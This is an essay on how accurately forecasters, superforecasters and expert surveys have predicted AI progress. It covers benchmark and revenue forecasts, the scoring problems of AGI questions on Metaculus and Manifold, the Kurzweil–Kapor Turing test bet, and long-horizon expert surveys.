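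Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to people's views of long-run risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

People who already expected AI to advance quickly might have done better. The website AI Digest tested such a group with a survey about 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had found it through X or the site's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

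The research group Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened. The starting values for the benchmarks are the best results at the end of 2024, and the last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the true answer. (Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals.)

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
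| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where human experts score 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
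| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI calculated the OSWorld interval figure when the result stood at 66.3%, before a later correction.)

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and far better than a forecast of no change. The biggest miss was on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because releasing a model that is good at hacking leads to scrutiny.

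The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced a model called o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two and was almost exactly right.

The intervals are more encouraging. Across all the questions, about 77% of the 80% intervals contained the right answer, so these respondents were only slightly overconfident. But there were only seven questions, and everyone's interval on a question was scored against the same outcome, so a single surprise like the jump in revenue could change the figure a lot.

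Epoch AI considered whether an outdated starting figure explained the revenue miss. The survey had used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so the respondents, though unusually optimistic about AI, had still underestimated what customers would pay.

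Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to tell much. On the weapons question, many respondents thought mainly about whether a model could invent a new kind of weapon. They gave too little weight to the other way of reaching the higher rating, helping someone with basic training make a known one.

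The organisers had a stake in the results. The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, worked with AI Digest on the survey. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ruled on the answers and chose the scoring method. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. His colleagues who appeared under their own names came 10th, 16th and 41st. The questions had numerical answers and the organisers published their reasons for each ruling, which limits how much any bias could have affected the results.

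### The forecasts for 2026

A new edition of the survey closed in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up people's work). The organisers can't score it until the year ends, but forecasts that some of the same people published elsewhere give an idea of how it is going.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, for which she had forecast about $17 billion. For December 2026 she forecast annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. She also expected AI systems to succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from just under five hours, and to score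 about 80% on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier.

All three medians look low. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says that by early March she had decided her figure for programming tasks was too conservative. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion of annualised revenue by July. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd also reports that the best FrontierMath score was 94% by September.

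Todd, who writes about careers and AI, also underestimated AI progress. On an expert panel in August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI passed it within months. He gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread benchmark scores. He now thinks that at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that looks stuck near the bottom may be improving quickly.

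AI systems that make forecasts have this problem too, although on general questions they are now about as good as the best people. In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus's contest between bots and professional forecasters, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead could easily be due to chance, and it was about 20 points a year earlier.

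Yet Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September. The 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.00.

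Alexander adds that some experts think there is nothing to explain. They have a point, since most of these misses have a common cause. If AI speeds up unexpectedly, forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue will all be too low, and ten such misses may carry little more information than one. But this excuse weakens each time AI speeds up unexpectedly, because a forecaster who was surprised by fast progress in 2023 and again in 2025 had reason to raise the forecasts for 2026.

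### What the scores exposed

In 2022, a government that wanted to know how soon AI would be good at mathematics could reasonably have asked superforecasters, who had earned their reputation by being right about other things. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Without written probabilities, they could have said in 2022 that a gold medal was unlikely for some years, and in 2025 that it had come a little early. They can't explain away a 2.3% forecast like that. The comparison with the experts also depends on the numbers, because both groups thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely and would have sounded much the same in words.

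The tournament also tested the belief that forecasting skill carries over from one set of subjects to another. The superforecasters kept their advantage over the public but had none over the experts, and they did worse than the experts on the four AI outcomes. RAND's anonymous Delphi panels could not have produced this kind of finding.

The superforecasters' views have since changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a spring 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Four years earlier, the superforecasters had expected less progress than the experts. They may have learned from their scores, but they had also watched AI improve, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

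So far the consequences for forecasters have been mild. Good forecasters won prizes or a place on a leaderboard, and bad ones suffered some embarrassment. Cotra and Todd both published their misses and explained what went wrong. Todd thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes.

### Questions that are easy to score

Sackman complained in 1974 that most Delphi questions had no verifiable answer. Tournament organisers have largely fixed this, but they may have chosen questions because the answers are easy to check, whether or not those answers matter much.

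Choosing questions that are easy to specify can bias the results as well as narrow them. Cotra says she picked her milestones for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them easier for AI systems too. A company can train a model to do a task if success is precisely defined. Some AI developers, for example, have staff whose job is to raise their model's score on SWE-Bench Verified. If AI improves fastest on benchmarks, a forecaster who underestimates benchmark scores could still be right about everything else.

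Epoch AI similarly points out that RE-Bench's tasks give clear feedback and that few of them run in parallel. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and much less certainty about whether an idea has worked. The 2025 forecasters correctly predicted that AI would outscore human experts on RE-Bench, but this doesn't show that AI could replace researchers.

The scores may therefore not reflect the main disagreement about AI. Lifland expects human-level AI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much weight they give to benchmark progress. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every benchmark in the survey and get identical scores. Similarly, in 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030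 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later.

Revenue partly answers the objection that benchmarks exaggerate AI progress, because nobody can train a model directly on revenue and it depends on whether customers find AI worth paying for. Forecasters underestimated revenue, as they did most benchmarks, and their error on revenue was larger than on any benchmark. Had they overestimated revenue while underestimating benchmarks, that would have supported the objection. Public concern does offer some support for it, because respondents expected concern to grow much more than it did, although concern measures what people worry about rather than what AI can do.

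The 2026 survey also asks about uplift, which is closer to what the disagreement is about but much harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a study by the evaluation group METR that found AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about four times. A forecast of "twice as fast" would be well off by either measure, too high by METR's figures and too low by Anthropic's.

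## When a question about AI cannot be settled cleanly

Many forecasters want to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term loosely means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. Anyone scoring these forecasts has to choose a more definite milestone to stand in for AGI, and may not find out for years that it was a bad choice.

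### Four criteria for "weakly general" AI

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. About 1,800 people have forecast the date. A single system has to meet all four criteria in the table.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in a test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
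| Winograd schemas | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Yes |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Yes |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explore all 24 rooms of a 1984 Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | Not in a way that has closed the question |

(An example of a Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Readers know that "it" is the trophy, and that it would be the suitcase if the last word were "small".)

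In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suggested that the Atari game was the only criterion for weak AGI still unmet. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing a weak Turing test. The question requires one system to meet all the criteria, though a newer model can presumably do what these older ones did.

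The Turing test is the more doubtful item on his list. In a 2025 experiment, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes, as a trader pointed out on Manifold's prediction market *AGI When?*. In the much harder Loebner contest, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and a program needed to fool half of the four judges to win silver. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls this the hardest of the four criteria in a Metaculus question, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The post's writer found that hard to imagine, and no system met them all by then.

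The contest also left a lot to luck. If a machine imitated people so well that every judge had to guess, it would still have about a 31% chance of failing to fool at least two of the four judges.

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Current models may well be able to manage it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar games. Its overall score was 62.7% with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. A criterion about what "the system" can do should specify whether such software counts. Someone also has to run the Atari test, and AI companies have little to gain from it.

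The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the Metaculus question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and says this game has kept it open. That overstates what AI could do in 2020, but it is a reasonable description of AI in 2026.

### What the median was measuring

In early 2020 the median forecast for weakly general AI was about 2050. By 2023 it had moved to January 2026, The Decoder reported. That month passed, and in June 2026 the median on Metaculus was 23 June 2028. Later that year it was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

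Between 2023 and June 2026, the median date moved almost two and a half years later, even though AI improved faster than most forecasters expected during that period. Some of this is the drift that affects any forecast of an event that hasn't happened yet. Forecasters had probably also learned how much the date depended on the slowest criterion. If each of the four criteria has an 80% chance of being met by some date, and they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 41%. They aren't independent, because one good model would probably meet several of them, but the date still depends on the last one to be met.

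None of the four criteria involves research, so the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 couldn't close the question, and neither could a proof of any other famous conjecture. AI learned to do research mathematics before anyone had settled two of the criteria, although in 2020 it was natural to assume that a machine capable of such work would already have passed a school exam, passed a conversation test with a judge and beaten an old video game.

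This makes the scores hard to interpret. A forecaster who in 2023 gave an 80% chance to weakly general AI arriving by the end of January 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.64, though she may have been nearly right about AI. A sceptic who said 20% gets a better score of 0.04, but may have been right mainly because of the Atari game requirement.

Other questions that depend on the arrival of AGI have the same problem. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. But if nobody tests an AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the criteria for weakly general AI, superintelligence could arrive before those criteria are met. Metaculus also has a series of questions about the world "five years after AGI", in which forecasters give human extinction a 1% chance and expect the share of Americans with jobs to fall to about 40%. Nobody can score these forecasts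 until someone fixes a date for AGI.

### Questions that lose their subject

The Loebner Prize made another question hard to settle. Its organisers held the last contest in 2019, in a new format without judges. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* opened in 2021, and its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, although the award was no longer offered. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

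A better-known question was Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which drew 791 forecasters. It closed with a forecast of 60%, and in December 2024 it still had no ruling. Without a contest, a ruling would depend on someone's opinion of how a machine would have done in one. On Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 people had forecast that AGI would follow after about 1.3 years. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a University of Cambridge centre for AI research, notes that researchers had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years before.

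A company can also remove what a question measures. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion (its models' ability to change people's minds) from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published that April, removed persuasion from the company's framework for severe risks and said other policies would cover it. The organisers recorded the answer as "N/A", according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. OpenAI also abolished the low and medium levels in the same update, which could have spoiled the survey's questions about a rise from low to medium if they had still been open.

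A literal judge could also have defensibly ruled "no" instead of "N/A". The answer to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* depends on whether OpenAI will have reported a persuasion score of "High or higher" by the end of 2025, and a company that has stopped rating persuasion won't report a high score. A "no" would have given the median forecast a Brier score of 0.16. But it would have rewarded people for guessing a change of company policy, when the question was meant to be about how persuasive the models were.

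Annulling a question protects forecasters from that kind of accident, but it also removes the forecast from their track records. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Metaculus annulled it when the community forecast was 90%. That forecast would have earned a good score of 0.01 if the answer was yes and a poor score of 0.81 if it was no, but neither was recorded.

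There are few figures on how often this happens to AI questions. In the 2025 survey, it happened to one question out of 11, or 9%. One case is very little to base a rate on, but the survey covered only a year, and over longer periods there is more time for the subject of a question to disappear. If 9% of questions were lost every year, 38% would be gone after five years. Platforms could publish the share of questions they annul, and the forecasts made on them, beside their accuracy scores.

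### Markets without their author

Manifold users write their own questions, bet play money on them and usually decide the answers themselves. One user, RemNi, created a series of questions on whether AGI would arrive before 2025, before 2026 and so on up to 2048. The description required a system that could in theory do any intellectual task a person can, and that could "learn quickly, and learn from experience". RemNi then deleted the account, so nobody was left to explain how quickly a system had to learn to qualify.

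In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator asked traders to help choose a clearer definition. One candidate was an extreme Turing test, in which AI experts would ask questions for hours and people with science doctorates would serve as the human comparison. The other was a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over the job of an employee who works from home. The moderator disclosed that they were betting heavily against AGI in the next few years. They leaned towards the Turing test to avoid any suspicion of bias, because the remote-worker definition seemed harder to meet.

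Many traders disliked that choice. Some had bet "no" on the understanding that passing a Turing test wouldn't count. Another trader thought even the remote-worker criterion was too weak, since a machine might do a programmer's job without learning anything from it. One asked why the criteria should change just because their author had left. Cancelling the markets was unpopular too, because it could take back profits traders had made years before.

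The moderator handled the conflict of interest openly, but any choice would have moved money from some traders to others. It hardly mattered for 2026, when the price implied a 1.1% chance of AGI, but the same definition would apply to the markets that run to 2048. (A different Manifold market whose creator had also left, *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, had traders arguing over whether an employee's joke was a hint.)

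The moderator had suggested copying the criteria of *AGI When?*, but these were marked as a draft. Traders in that market bet on the year in which an AI able to pass a demanding Turing test will exist. The expected year was 2031 in April 2025, 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 by May 2026. Because this is an average, a few bets on distant years can move it a lot. When it stood at 2031, one trader calculated that 62% of the probability lay between 2025 and 2029. Even so, thirteen months of rapid progress can hardly have put such an AI fifteen years further away. More likely, traders came to doubt that anyone would hold the test or build an AI to pass it. One trader thought that no test was planned. Another expected one in 2029, to settle a bet of Kurzweil's, but argued that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass.

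### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 has a planned test and written rules. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, take two of the seats and choose a third member with a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge chats by text with all four for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The computer has to pass two tests:

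- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

A computer that imitated humans perfectly could still fail. If each judge guessed at random which of the four participants was the machine, the computer would fool two or more judges only 84% of the time, and the ranking requirement would lower its chance of passing further.

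The rules proved useful in 2014, when the press reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Without them, Kurzweil could have declared victory fifteen years early. The chatbot had needed to convince only 30% of the judges that it was human, in five-minute conversations. The Daily Dot explained why Kapor owed nothing. Kurzweil agreed that the program fell short, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long run of dubious claims.

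Detailed rules haven't made forecasters agree. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Two markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave him 52% and 55%, though perhaps not on the same date.

The rules may also lead to the wrong conclusion about a machine's intelligence. Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks would let a machine pass without fully human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, a machine can be far more capable than a person and still fail because it knows too much, answers too fast or won't invent a childhood. The rules can be changed if they turn out to be unfair, unworkable, inconsistent or contrary to Turing's intent. But while both men are available, they both have to agree to a change, and by then one of them will stand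 to lose the bet if the rules change.

### Precise criteria or a judge

People who write questions about AGI can name a specific test, which anyone can check but which may not measure what they care about. Or they can ask directly whether AGI exists, and then someone has to judge. For most of the questions above, the writers tried to avoid relying on a judge and ran into the problem with tests instead.

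Some questions depend on a named person's judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The answer will be easy to check, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's behaviour as well as AI progress. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of existing by 2030, and that Bostrom would affirm it in time in half of those cases, should answer 15%. The superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 9% therefore can't be read as their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030.

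Questions about what companies say are equally easy to check. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and the answer was no. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space summed up the view of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as "Greg says AGI is here". If Metaculus had asked the same question about that model, the answer might have been yes, based on a claim by someone with a commercial interest in making it.

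Metaculus combines the two approaches in a harder question about when the first "general" AI will arrive, for which the median forecast is November 2030. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and have general robotic abilities. The rules, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, also require that Metaculus's administrators consider the Turing test well designed. Even so, traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the system that meets these criteria falling short of real AGI. The market's creator will decide whether it does by personal impression.

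A panel is better than one judge if the organisers name its members before anyone forecasts and include people who disagree, as Kurzweil and Kapor did. Specifying only "industry experts" isn't enough. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refused to bet under that rule because they considered such experts biased. The panel doesn't have to agree, because forecasters could predict the share of its members who will say "yes". If the forecast is p and the actual share is x, a score of (p − x)² is still lowest on average when p is the share the forecaster expects. Forecasters therefore still get their best expected score by being honest, and a split panel produces an answer instead of an annulment.

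Some people now use AI systems as judges. On Manifold's *AI singularity props*, an AI clarifies the criteria and rules on the answers. Cotra used two models, Sol and Fable, to help grade her 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence. Both rated it likely that AI had already produced a game of the kind she had described, because some games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that people had done more of the work than the advertisements implied. AI judges are cheap and quick, but they can take marketing at face value, and the questions are often about the companies that make them.

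Organisers can also combine many indicators, so that one odd criterion matters less. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AGI score that averages ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%, according to Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released*. That market counts AGI as a score above 95%. A system with no ability in one of the ten areas can't get past 90%, so one area can still decide the outcome, as with the Atari game. Asking people to forecast what the score will be at the end of each year would avoid this.

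When a live question's criteria need to change, rewriting them is unfair to people who have already forecast on it, but organisers can leave the question open and start a revised one beside it. Metaculus could ask its question about weakly general AI again without the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement. The gap between the two medians would show how much that requirement affects the forecast date.

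## Long-horizon surveys of AI experts

Anyone can forecast the arrival of AGI on Metaculus. People who work on AI or study it answer similar questions in surveys, and journalists often quote the results as what experts believe. Most of the dates in these surveys are decades away, and rewording a question can shift them more than several years of progress in AI can.

### Three rounds of one survey

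Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest of these surveys, with different colleagues each round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which went to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The second round, in 2022, drew on the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from October 2023. For that round, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six venues, and offered each respondent $50.

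The surveys defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

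Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The table lists the years in which the average curve reaches 10% or 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
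| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The low response rates would bias the results if the people who answered held unusual views. The invitations said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, which made it harder for people to opt in because of their opinions. But researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, so the survey underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so the mix of countries can also shift the result.

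The survey figures don't quite fit the consistent shift towards earlier estimates described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which the review cites, put a 50% chance of HLMI around the middle of the century. Grace's first survey gave a later date, which had hardly moved six years afterwards. The date then came forward 13 years in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

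### How wording moves the date

Half of the respondents in 2023 named the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally, and their combined estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 depends partly on that decision.

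The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is stranger. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Yet respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons. Before the question about labour, respondents had to think about particular occupations, including truck drivers and surgeons, and name one that would be among the last to go. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. (When they named a late occupation, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers against 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians. Three years later, computing and mathematics are among the fields where AI has advanced most.)

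Two journalists could quote the same survey of AI researchers, one reporting that they expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2040 and the other that they don't expect this until 2116. Respondents probably had no date in mind beforehand and worked one out from whatever the question brought to their attention. Estimates of risk can be even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

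Comparisons between rounds are more reliable because the questions stayed the same. Even the 34-year estimate from 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year estimate from 2022, so respondents had come to expect HLMI sooner. The researchers also checked whether adding four venues had caused the change, and found that respondents from the original two had similar views to the rest.

### Milestones that have come due

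Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive can hardly be scored yet. In 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. A forecaster who thought HLMI impossible would have scored zero, and one who gave it a 20% chance would have scored 0.04, so the scores barely distinguish very different views.

The surveys also covered narrower tasks, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. The table shows six that AI has since managed. Each forecast is the year by which respondents, taken together, gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible.

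| Task | Survey | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2022–2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2023 | By 2028 | About 2025 |
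| Download and fine-tune an open language model, from a one-sentence request | 2023 | By 2028 | About 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

Respondents' forecasts were a few years too late for four of these tasks and about 25 years too late for the two hardest mathematical ones. By 2023 they had partly corrected the mathematical error, forecasting that AI would succeed at the Putnam competition within ten years. But in the same survey they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous unsolved problem, which it did in three.

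A table of tasks that AI has already done can't show whether respondents were too pessimistic overall, because it leaves out the tasks they expected too soon. The 2016 survey also produced the missed dates for Angry Birds and folding laundry. Such misses are hard to prove, however, because a task counted as feasible when a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Nobody may have tried very hard at Angry Birds, so a respondent can always say that a laboratory could have done it. Under this definition, events can show that a forecast was too late but seldom that it was too early, which is the reverse of the problem with predicted dates for human-level AI.

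A fairer test would score every task. The 2016 respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods usually had to estimate how likely each task was to be feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in 2026, so anyone with the data could compute Brier scores for the whole list after deciding what counts as feasible. The scores would describe only the group's accuracy. Grace and colleagues told respondents that the results would be anonymous, so readers cannot tell which researchers were right.

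### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The same people answer new questions about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025. The panel had 339 experts, of whom about 40% were computer scientists, 35% worked on policy, 15% in industry, and 10% were economists. About 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public answered the same questions.

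Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote down their reasons. For many quantities, they estimated a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. This let Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, which the range from a Delphi panel can't do. Disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

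Many questions specify a date and a measurement. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, up from about 4% in late 2024, and use 7% of the country's electricity. Experts generally expected faster change than the public did, and slightly faster change than the superforecasters, but much slower change than the heads of the leading AI companies.

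LEAP is too young to have much of a track record, but two early results suggest that the panel was too cautious. In summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and the public's median was 50%. Todd reported a score of 94% by September 2026. Since the record score can't fall, both medians will be too low when the question closes.

The second result concerns the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that the experts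 expected in eight months had come in less than three weeks. The two misses aren't independent, since both reflect the same burst of progress.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by August 2025, when LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The median expert gave chances of 10%, 20% and 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

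Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One skeptical expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Other skeptics argued that such problems needed new concepts, which AI could not invent.

AI solved the first of them about a year after the survey. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an internal model to work on all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that the equations of fluid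 motion can break down, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI said it would not claim the Clay Institute's prize, The Pioneer reported.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers the next day.

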